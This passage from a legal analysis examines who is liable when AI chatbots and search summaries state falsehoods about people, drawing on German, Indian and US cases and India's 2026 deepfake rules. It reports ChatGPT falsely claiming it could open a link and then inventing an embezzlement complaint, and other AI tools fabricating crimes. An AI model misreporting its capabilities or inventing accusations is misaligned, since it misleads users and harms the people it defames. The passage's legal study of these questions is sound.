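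None of this decides who is liable for a false answer. The exemptions and the duties of very large services are in different chapters of the DSA, so a service can have those duties without being exempt from liability for a given sentence. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that the alternative label, "platform", would have given OpenAI a liability shield by implying that users supply a model's output. That probably overstates the difference between the labels, because the DSA also treats search engines as intermediaries, and neither label makes a provider's own statement someone else's.

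### The Munich case

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publishing house with 12 brands. In January 2026, when people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Accepting the suggestion could bring up an "AI Overview", the generated summary that Google places with its search results. One began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", and described subscription traps, unreachable telephone lines and frequent changes of name. It advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A similar overview appeared six days later. Both linked the shop to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

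The publishing house and a subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at the email address they had used. It pointed them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The publishers then obtained an interim injunction from one of Munich's regional courts. In the judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating most of the accusations.

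German law lets a person whose rights are under attack demand that an "interferer" stop, whether or not the interferer was careless. A direct interferer causes the infringement itself, while an indirect one contributes to somebody else's and usually has to act only after a warning. German courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, but the Munich judges treated Google as a direct one because they regarded the overviews as Google's own content.

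The judges gave three main reasons. First, the overviews did more than list pages, since they answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under headings found in none of the sources and ended with advice. Second, and more importantly, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection to the other companies. Third, if the law treated the overviews as search results, the people they accused could be left without a remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation, and Google would have to act only if the illegality was obvious. The judges also relied on Google's control over the system, since Google had introduced it and only Google could influence its algorithms.

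The argument about remedies is weaker than the other two, because a rule requiring Google to check any substantiated complaint would also protect victims, even if Google were not the author. The judges left open whether a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. Google can therefore argue in a later case that it is entitled to a warning first.

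### Search results, autocomplete and readers who could check

Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not examine pages before listing them and has to act only after a specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. Its reasons were that nobody could use the internet without search engines and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an AI Overview. They considered the overview a convenience, because links already make the mass of information usable, and they noted that Google can compare it with the linked pages without contacting anyone.

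The other ruling, a 2013 Federal Court of Justice decision on autocomplete, helped Google less than the company had hoped. The court held that search suggestions are Google's own content, but that the company's duty to act ordinarily begins when it learns of the infringement. The Munich judges distinguished the two features because autocomplete suggests a question, whereas the overview writes an answer based on its own weighing of the sources.

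Google also argued that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links. The judges applied a press-law rule about people who read only the front page. If a headline is a complete statement on its own, the newspaper is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the overviews did not indicate that they might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link. A prominent warning might weaken part of this reasoning, but probably not the rule that a speaker remains liable for a claim that readers could have disproved.

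The court also rejected Google's objection that its system no longer displayed the text. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition, and the judges could not rule out that the algorithms would produce the accusations again. This reasoning is a serious problem for developers, who can seldom promise that a model will never generate a particular claim.

### What the publishers did not win

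Two requests failed. The overviews had also associated the publishers with a debt-collection agency, but the judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, and the publishers had not shown it was false. Google did have to prove the more serious factual accusations, and anonymous customer reviews were not sufficient evidence.

The publishers also objected to the statement that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. The judges held that neither overview contained this statement and that readers could at most infer it. This is puzzling, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by describing a known scam that involves the same practices. Perhaps the judges thought this description applied to the scam and not to the publishers, but they did not explain.

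Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, or detention of its managers if it does not pay. The publishers received no damages. The order is not limited to Germany. In July 2026 the University of Technology Sydney reported that Google intended to appeal (UTS, 2026). Because this was an interim proceeding, an appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and could not continue to the Federal Court of Justice.

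### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

Frankfurt's regional court had considered AI Overviews earlier, under competition law. Doctors complained that a summary about penis enlargement was wrong and diverted patients from their websites. The judges accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominance in search, according to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*. That reasoning is of little use against a small developer. The court still refused an injunction on 10 September 2025 because the text, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*.

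In August 2025 the Grok chatbot's public account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the claim in an interim order of 23 September 2025, without an oral hearing. It held that the account's operator had adopted the statements by presenting them on its account, and that users would give them particular weight because Grok described its answers as based on facts. The published order omits the operator's name, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* gives as xAI. The ruling is a weak test of the arguments available to developers because the company had an opportunity to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true.

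On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm ruled against a deployer, Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. Asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on its website answered yes, and in later replies it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under the law against unfair competition, which bans misleading claims about a business's qualifications. The association, which has published the judgment, won on all its claims. Aesthetify must stop making the false statements and pay €260 in warning costs.

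The company said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on correct material from the company's website, and that the system answered autonomously. The judges replied that a chatbot is a technical tool, not a third party, and that the company plainly controlled it. The company had stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a keyword filter, so it could have done so before launch. The judges also rejected the idea that consumers know to check AI answers, and thought many people trust machines more than humans. They did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

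Another Munich judgment, from a 2025 copyright case over song lyrics, suggests an answer to that. According to the headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, the operator of a language model is responsible for infringing outputs because it controls the act. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but not through simple prompts. An appeal is listed at Munich's higher regional court.

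### How far the rulings reach

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts reaching the same result under different statutes. The pattern is real, but the decisions behind it carry limited authority. The Munich, Frankfurt and Hamburg decisions on false statements were all interim. The Hamm court issued a full judgment, but at first instance, because German law sends such suits by consumer associations straight to a higher regional court. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the decision was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Even a ruling on that appeal might do little to clarify the DSA, since the Hamm case was about misleading advertising.

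None of these decisions binds a court in another member state. Only the Court of Justice can give the hosting exemption one meaning across the Union, and the Munich judges did not ask it to. A Hungarian court asked it a related question in 2025, in a copyright dispute over Google's chatbot. The question was whether the provider is the one reproducing a press article when the chatbot displays part of it in reply to a user's instruction. An answer would help show whether EU law attributes a reply to the user or to the company that runs the system, though copyright and defamation have different rules.

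### The invented crime in a German court

Under the Munich court's reasoning, the accountant has a good claim to an injunction. The accusation of fraud did not appear on any web page, the user asked a neutral question, and the developer controls the system. A chatbot that answers without searching is even less like a list of links than an AI Overview is. Because the accusation is so damaging, the developer would probably have to prove that it is true. The accountant would need evidence that the chatbot gave the answer, such as the emails and printouts that the publishers used.

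The German approach is also stricter about accurate paraphrase than *Roommates*, under which a developer has a good defence. The Munich judges held that Google had adopted even accusations that might have come from customer reviews, because it had put them in its own words. If higher courts agree, the hosting exemption will do little to protect developers whose models paraphrase.

Compensation for the lost clients is harder to get. German law generally requires intent or negligence for damages, and none of the rulings on false statements decided whether a developer was negligent. Aesthetify should have foreseen questions about its doctors' qualifications, but a developer whose chatbot answers questions about anyone cannot prepare for every name. Such a developer has much less excuse after it receives a complaint.

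The accountant can also rely on the General Data Protection Regulation, the Union's privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate and allows people to claim compensation for violations. The Munich judges did not apply it in the publishers' case because it protects only natural persons. The privacy group noyb relied on it in 2025, when it complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had said a Norwegian man was convicted of murdering two of his children. Classifying the developer as a host may not defeat such a claim. In *Russmedia* (2025), which concerned a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, the Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under the privacy law.

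## Intermediary in India: Section 79 and the 2026 rules

India has written rules for intermediaries that specifically address tools for generating realistic images and sound, but its government has not settled whether a company that runs such a tool is an intermediary. The answer depends on the Information Technology Act 2000. Under section 79, the Act's safe harbour, an intermediary that meets certain conditions is not liable under other laws for third-party information that it hosts or makes available.

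### Acting on behalf of another person

Section 2(1)(w) of the Act defines an intermediary as anyone who "on behalf of another person" receives, stores or transmits a particular electronic record, or provides a service with respect to it. Because the definition applies to each record separately, X can be an intermediary for a user's post but not for a message it writes itself. The Act's examples include internet providers, web hosts, online marketplaces, search engines and cyber cafes.

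A chatbot developer can reasonably argue that it is an intermediary, because the user's prompt is a record and answering it is a service provided for the user. The definition's mention of search engines also helps. A search engine seldom indexes a page because the page's owner asked it to, so the words "on behalf of" can't be very strict. But the accountant in the invented crime case complains about the reply, not the prompt, and it is hard to name the person on whose behalf the developer supplied the accusation, since the user only asked a question.

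Section 11 of the same Act also favours the accountant. It attributes an electronic record to its originator, even if a system programmed by or for the originator sent it automatically. Parliament wrote the section with electronic contracts in mind. The Act's definition of an originator also excludes intermediaries, so a developer can reply that the argument is circular. Still, the section is some evidence that the legislators of 2000 did not think automation turned a company's message into somebody else's.

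### Testing a chatbot against section 79

Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability only if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it limits itself to providing access to a communication system that carries or stores third parties' information, which describes an internet provider much better than a chatbot. The second is that it does not initiate the transmission, select its receiver, or select or modify the information in it. In either case, the intermediary must also exercise due diligence and follow the government's rules.

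An ordinary chatbot probably does not initiate the transmission, because it replies only when a user writes to it. It usually does not select the receiver either, since the reply goes to whoever asked. A companion app that sends a teenager an unprompted message does initiate the transmission, which could matter in the encouraged suicide case.

The ban on selecting or modifying information is much harder to comply with. A language model selects every fragment of its answer, and it rewrites what it finds on retrieved pages. The developer's best reply is that no human does the selecting. Indian courts have given this kind of argument some weight. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), a music company sued over songs that users had uploaded, and the Delhi High Court held that MySpace had not modified them merely because its software changed their format and inserted advertisements. But those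 songs came from users, whereas the model itself produced the sentence about the accountant's conviction.

Courts have also disagreed about how much a service may do before it loses protection. In *Amazon v. Amway* (2020), the Delhi High Court held that section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries, a distinction close to the European active-role test. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), on Google's sale of a removal company's trademark as an advertising keyword, the same court called Google an active participant and held that it could not rely on section 79 if the advertisements infringed the mark. *Amway* is the better precedent for a developer, but a court following it would still have to apply the statutory words "select or modify".

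An intermediary also loses protection if it conspired in the unlawful act, or abetted, aided or induced it. A family could argue that a chatbot induced a suicide by presenting it as a reasonable way out. But the section refers to inducement by the intermediary itself, so the family would have to persuade a court that the software's words were the company's conduct, which is also the main issue in the safe harbour dispute.

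### Actual knowledge after Shreya Singhal

Section 79 also withdraws protection from an intermediary that has actual knowledge of unlawful material and does not quickly remove it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean only knowledge of a court order or government notification. The judges reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of removal requests and should not have to decide which are legitimate.

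The accountant's letter of complaint therefore has less effect in India than in Europe, where it can end a host's exemption. If a chatbot developer did qualify under section 79, it could in principle wait for a court order before correcting the invented crime. The rule has exceptions. In the MySpace case, the Delhi High Court accepted that a specific notice from a copyright owner could be enough, and the government's rules let a person depicted in a sexual image demand its removal directly.

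The reach of Shreya Singhal is also in dispute. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send removal notices. The court held that Shreya Singhal concerned an earlier set of rules and did not govern the current ones. X said it would appeal.

### Hosting a model and running one

Suppose a university uploads a model's weights to a file-sharing site. The weights are an electronic record that the site stores on the university's behalf, so the site is clearly an intermediary for them. The site did not select or modify them.

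If the site also runs the model on its own servers so that visitors can type in questions, its machines produce the answers. But it still provides a service for the university, and it chose neither the training data nor the standing instructions. A court could treat the site as passing on the output of the university's system, which would make the university the third party. This argument is reasonable, but a company that answers with its own model can't make it, because no one else supplied the system. If the site adds instructions, filters or its own fine-tuning, its position moves closer to the developer's.

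Many commercial arrangements lie in between. A bank that builds a chatbot on a developer's model might call the developer its supplier, while the developer might say that it processes the bank's records on the bank's behalf. The definition of an intermediary probably covers the developer's handling of those records, but section 79 does not necessarily cover a false statement the model adds to them.

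### The rules of February 2026

The government's rules specify the due diligence that section 79 requires. The main set dates from 2021. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended it on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, through the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). The amendment introduced the term "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for a real one. The term excludes routine editing, good-faith documents, and changes made only for purposes such as accessibility or translation.

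Text also falls outside it. The ministry's published FAQ confirms this, according to *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. JSA (2026), another law firm, says more cautiously that text-only output "may not" be covered. The new duties are therefore of little use to the accountant, or to a family whose child died after months of typed conversation. They would also not cover written instructions for an attack, even though the rules list material about explosives and weapons among the things that tools must not generate.

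Any intermediary whose service may "enable, permit, or facilitate" the creation or spread of synthetic material has three main duties:

- It must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing unlawful synthetic material. The rules specifically mention child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events.
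- It must prominently label all other synthetic material. The October 2025 draft required the label to fill at least 10% of the content, but the final version leaves the size to the company.
- Where technically feasible, it must embed permanent metadata, including a unique identifier that shows which company's system made the file. It may not offer users a way to remove the label or the metadata.

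Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. If a network knowingly permits material that breaks the rules, or fails to act on it, the rules treat it as having failed in its due diligence.

The amendment shortened several deadlines. An intermediary now has three hours instead of 36 to comply with a court order or an official removal notice, and two hours instead of 24 to act on an individual's complaint about a sexual image, including a morphed one. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the ministry's answers to common questions, gives the example of a notice that arrives at 11:00 a.m. and requires compliance by 2:00 p.m. Nishith Desai Associates expects companies to remove too much because they have so little time to judge each request.

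An intermediary that breaks the rules loses section 79 protection, though a claimant or prosecutor must still prove a wrong, as after the loss of Section 230 immunity. The amendment states that an intermediary does not lose protection by removing material under the rules, including with automated tools, so an Indian service in Prodigy's position would not lose protection for moderating. That clarification covers removing material and blocking access to it, but does not mention labels. On a literal reading, a tool that stamps a mark on a user's picture has modified it. A court would surely not punish a company for following the rules, but the gap shows that duties for generators fit awkwardly in a section designed for carriers.

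### Do the rules make generating tools intermediaries?

A developer can argue that, under the 2026 rules, a company offering an image generator can be an intermediary. The ministry wrote duties for intermediaries whose tools generate images, so it must think such intermediaries exist, and a warning that a company will lose its safe harbour makes sense only if the company had one. Courts also prefer readings that give every part of a rule some effect.

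The 2026 rules are weak evidence that a stand-alone AI generator is an intermediary, because the duties they place on generation tools apply only "where an intermediary offers" such a tool. A social network that adds an image generator to its app is already an intermediary for its users' posts, and so is a messaging service that carries deepfakes made elsewhere. The rules would therefore still have effect if stand-alone generators were not intermediaries. A ministry also cannot use rules to widen a protection that Parliament limited by statute. If an image tool selects or modifies information within the meaning of section 79, labelling its output will not restore its immunity.

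The definition and the safe harbour are also separate. A company could be an intermediary, and so owe the duties, while its generated output remains outside section 79, much as ChatGPT can have the duties of a very large search engine in the European Union without being exempt from liability for its answers. This reading fits the text best, but it has an odd result. The main penalty for neglecting the duties is losing a protection that a stand-alone generator may never have had, so the threat is most serious for social networks and weakest for a company that only generates content. Such a company might even prefer to argue that it is not an intermediary, to escape the duties.

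### Drafts that followed

On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a further amendment, which would oblige intermediaries to comply with its advisories, guidelines and clarifications, according to Mondaq's *India's Evolving Intermediary Framework* (2026). In March 2024 the ministry had issued an advisory telling platforms to obtain government permission before offering under-tested AI models in India, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later after protests. Lawyers doubted that the advisory was binding, but under the proposed amendment an intermediary that ignored a similar one could put its safe harbour at risk.

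In April the ministry extended the consultation and proposed a stricter labelling rule that would require the label to stay visible throughout the content. Rediff's *AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the rule would apply to text as well as photographs, audio and video, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that leaves text out. When the government described the rules to Parliament at the end of July, it relied on the February amendment.

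In August, The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) described a new proposal to cut the removal deadline from 36 hours to three, require labels and metadata, and give companies two hours to handle complaints about nudity. All of these terms had been in force since February. The article also reproduces a news agency's post, dated 6 August, which cites the ministry as saying that the rules "have mandated" labelling. The newspaper probably mistook the existing rules for a new proposal, so its report is poor evidence of any change in the law.

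### What the government has said about AI developers

The government's India AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, recognised that the Act defines "intermediary" broadly but found it unclear how the definition applies to systems that generate content. They noted that section 79 was unlikely to protect many such systems, and recommended amending the Act to clarify how it classifies AI systems and who is liable for them. They did not recommend a general AI law at that stage.

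Within two months, users of X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and the results appeared publicly. On 2 January 2026 the ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about this, demanded a review of Grok's safeguards and warned that X could lose its section 79 protection. Indian news agencies, citing government sources, later reported that X had admitted falling short, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. The ministry treated X as an intermediary, which it plainly was for posts on its network. It did not need to decide whether a company that hosts a picture and also runs the tool that made it acts as an intermediary in generating it.

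*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April 2026 that, according to officials, a new government group was expected to push for a single legal framework covering the developers of language models and chatbots. On 29 July, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots and other generative tools are intermediaries. The junior minister Jitin Prasada replied in writing that both this and eligibility for section 79 depend on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions the system performs, Outlook India reported. The answer commits the government to very little, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that the February rules had already made all generative tools intermediaries. It also fits the Act, which defines an intermediary in relation to particular records rather than whole companies.

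Officials have been reviewing the safe harbour as part of their work on a proposed AI law. Outlook Business reports that they are looking for gaps in the Information Technology Act and discussing subjects that include AI agents that act with little supervision and the liability of companies that develop advanced models. It quotes Manish Mohta, the founder of a technology company, who argues that developers, deployers and users should share liability in proportion. His proposal would shift the argument away from how developers are classified, but a court can apportion liability only if the law first lets the claim against the developer proceed.

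On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). On 23 October he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*), a clear change from the Guidelines. The paper had still not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, 2026, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*).

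### What Indian courts have decided

No Indian court appears to have ruled on whether section 79 protects the operator of a chatbot or image generator from liability for its output. The best-known Indian suit against a chatbot developer, which the news agency ANI brought against OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024, is about copyright. The judge initially framed issues about the use of ANI's articles in training and in answers, fair dealing, and the court's jurisdiction over a foreign company, but none about section 79.

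Rulings on voice-cloning tools are closer to the question of developer liability. In *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures* (2024), a well-known singer sued companies whose products included software that could convert any recording into an imitation of his voice. The Bombay High Court granted an interim order and held that offering such a tool without a celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's personality rights, which are rights to control the commercial use of their name, voice and image. It took the same approach in a 2025 case that the singer Asha Bhosle brought against companies including Mayk, an American AI business. In both cases users choose which recording to convert, but the court held the toolmaker responsible for making the imitation possible. These are interim orders, made without full argument on safe harbour. They also protect famous people whose voices have a market value,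 so an unknown woman in a deepfake would need to rely mainly on privacy rights.

### The sexual deepfake in India

Suppose the woman in the sexual deepfake case lives in Delhi. The picture is synthetically generated information because it looks like a real photograph of a real person, and it is a kind that the image tool's developer must take reasonable measures to prevent. If the developer had no working filter, it did not meet the due diligence condition, and section 79 does not protect it.

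A developer whose user evaded a good filter is in a better position under the rules, which require only reasonable measures. But the developer must still satisfy section 79 itself, and adding a naked body to the user's photograph is hard to describe as anything other than modifying the information. The developer could argue that the user made the change and the tool only carried out the instruction, as a photo editor would. That argument is more plausible for a program that moves pixels where the user drags them than for a model that generates the body, so the developer would probably lose.

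The woman must then prove a wrong. The Act makes it a crime to publish or transmit sexually explicit material electronically, with up to five years in prison for a first offence and seven for a repeat. The user who circulated the picture plainly did this, but it is less certain that a developer "transmits" the picture by returning it to the one user who asked for it. The separate offence of publishing an image of a person's private area is a poor match because the body in the picture is not hers. A civil claim for invasion of privacy avoids these difficulties, though she would have to show that the developer, and not only the user, was responsible for the invasion. Product claims under the Consumer Protection Act 2019 raise different questions about defects and who may sue.

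Her quickest remedy is against the site where the picture is circulating. The site is an ordinary intermediary and has two hours to act once she complains. She does not need a court order. The rules also contemplate that a company whose tool made unlawful material may give the victim the user's identity, where the law allows it, which would help her sue the user.

Tracing the tool could be harder. The duty to embed an identifier applies only to synthetic material outside the prohibited categories, presumably because the drafters assumed that prohibited pictures would never be made. Unless the developer chooses to mark everything its model produces, the woman could have no way of showing which company's model made the deepfake.

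## Publisher: liability for false statements about people

If Section 230 does not bar a defamation claim, an American claimant must still prove that the publisher communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the statement caused damage, and that the publisher was at fault to some degree. Judges developed these elements for human speakers and writers. Most apply fairly easily to a generated sentence, but fault is harder to apply because a model has no knowledge or intentions that a court would recognise.

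### The elements one at a time

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in the radio host's case, quotes Georgia's test for a statement of fact. Readers must reasonably be able to understand the words as describing actual facts about the claimant. The test concerns the reader, so it doesn't matter that the model believes nothing. If a user asks a serious question and the chatbot answers that a named accountant has a fraud conviction, the answer looks like a statement of fact, but a comic story the user requested about the accountant robbing a bank does not.

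Publication requires only one reader other than the claimant, so an answer about the accountant counts if a prospective client sees it, but not if only the accountant does. Publication is hard to prove because chats are private and the next user may get a different answer. The accountant may never learn that a chatbot's answer is why clients stopped calling, whereas a person whom a newspaper libels can buy a copy.

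Falsity is easier to establish when a model invents a crime than when it overstates a real accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, describes suits by Sergii Grybniak against Google and X. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, and he settled the rest without admitting anything. He alleges that the companies' AI tools said a court had ruled that he committed fraud. According to the post, these are the eighth and ninth such claims in American courts, and newspapers often face similar ones. Minor inaccuracies don't make a report defamatory, but an accusation of fraud is very different from a finding of it.

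Many states presume damage from a written accusation of crime. But when the statement involves a matter of public concern, the Supreme Court limits a claimant who can't prove "actual malice" to compensation for harm they can show.

Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence to win, while a private person usually has to prove only negligence.

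### Whose knowledge counts

Writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Eugene Volokh points out that the knowledge at issue is the company's, not the AI's. A company's knowledge has to belong to particular people. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that stories in its own files contradicted. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the claimant had to show that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had it. Similarly, an accurate profile of the accountant somewhere in the training data doesn't show that anyone at the developer knew the accusation was false.

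At a newspaper, the person responsible for publishing a false statement is usually a reporter or an editor. At an AI company, no employee sees the statement before the user does. The claimant therefore has to find fault either in earlier decisions about how to build and test the system, or in what employees did after someone told them about the falsehood. Careless design can amount to negligence, but it rarely shows that anyone at the company knew the statement was false, so a public figure will usually need evidence that the company ignored a warning.

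### Walters v. OpenAI

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, a gun-rights group. According to OpenAI's brief, which relies on chat logs and sworn testimony, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, pasted a link to the complaint instead, and asked for a list of the accusations.

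The version Riehl was using had no internet access and little information about events after 2021. It first replied that it could not open links. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT summarised an imaginary case about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer. When he asked again whether it could read the link, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never been the treasurer. In response to further requests, ChatGPT produced a paragraph, reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, that accused Walters of "embezzling and misappropriating SAF's funds and assets for his own benefit". It also produced the full text of a complaint that did not exist.

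Riehl looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case, and called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. Within about 90 minutes he knew the story was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters entered the same requests and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued a month later without asking OpenAI for a correction.

Riehl had seen several warnings, including an instruction in OpenAI's terms of use to check answers and a line under the text box that read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. She ruled against Walters on every contested element.

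Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that she relied on ChatGPT's statements that it could not open the link and had no information about the period of the lawsuit. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he did not believe this answer. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Cason regarded this ground alone as sufficient. The ground depends heavily on who was reading, because a stranger without the real complaint would have had more reason to believe the output. Even Riehl, according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, suspected for a time that it might describe another lawsuit against Walters.

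On negligence, Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer could not run a language model without being liable for every error, however careful it had been. She is right that knowing errors will happen is not the same as carelessness. A developer can still be careless by leaving out a particular safeguard, but Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, objects that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard it then meets.

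Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, with a radio audience of 1.2 million for each quarter-hour, and that he had no evidence of actual malice. Nobody at OpenAI had known about the output. Goldman reads her reasoning as implying that a company's efforts to reduce errors rule out actual malice. Such a rule would go too far, since a company can work hard on accuracy in general and still ignore a letter reporting a false statement about one person.

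Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded under oath that the answer did him no harm. He could not rely on presumed damages without actual malice, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never requested a retraction. The ruling gives little guidance for a claimant who can show losses, because it came from a trial court and the facts were weak for the plaintiff.

### A solar company and a man with a similar name

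Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says it can show losses. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers told them that Google searches falsely showed the company had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued it. If the customers confirm this in court, Wolf River will have evidence that readers believed the statement and acted on it, which Walters lacked.

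Wolf River sued in a state court in March 2025. A letter served with the complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies generally prefer, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan held in January 2026 that Google had acted too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). An important question in the state court will be whether Wolf River is a public figure. If it is not, negligence is enough, and the argument will be about Google's design and testing.

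In a suit against Microsoft in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, Jeffery Battle claimed that Bing and the Copilot chatbot confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The generated summary stated that he had gone to prison for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and it linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. The alleged libel came from combining true facts about two different people.

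No court has ruled on that argument. On 23 October 2024 the judge paused the lawsuit and sent the dispute to private arbitration. The law firm BCLP's commentary *AI and Your Business Libel Risks* suggests that the outcome may never become known. This defence depends on an agreement between the claimant and the company, so the chatbot's terms would not bind the accountant in the invented crime case, who may never have used it.

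### Robby Starbuck's two suits

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the attack on the U.S. Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped the case after a settlement that August, under which he was to advise Meta on political bias in its AI (Claims Journal, 2026). The settlement left the legal questions unresolved.

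His suit against Google, filed in Delaware in October 2025, has produced the most detailed American opinion so far. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He wrote to Google again on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters. The suit concerns 22 statements that Google's tools allegedly generated between 14 August and 17 October, including accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

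In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck did not identify anyone who received the statements. Starbuck replied that two people had approached him about such claims, and that Google's chatbot had generated a figure of 2,843,917 users who received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he described as a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams allowed the figure because it was possible that the system kept such records and reported them correctly. She did the same with a generated "admission" that Google had deliberately biased the system against him.

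The chatbot's statements about itself are weak evidence. A model that invents a criminal record can also invent a user count or a confession, especially in reply to leading questions. Adams applied Delaware's lenient standard, under which a claim survives if success is possible, and she acknowledged that Starbuck might struggle to prove publication later. A federal court, which requires a plausible claim, might have disregarded such statements.

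The letters are a better basis for actual malice. Google argued that Starbuck had not disclosed their contents and had sent them to lawyers instead of the people responsible for the system. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same 22 statements and reached the right people, who then did nothing, but that is a lot to assume. If the letters complained about the Capitol riot claim, they could show that Google knew a repetition of it would be false, but not that anyone knew the system would invent a shooting.

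Starbuck also claims damages for distress, including fear of attack. Adams found this sufficient even under the Tennessee rules that Google wanted her to apply. Her opinion does not settle whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google accepted for this motion that it can. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have reached a trial verdict on an AI developer's liability for defamation.

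### What a disclaimer can do

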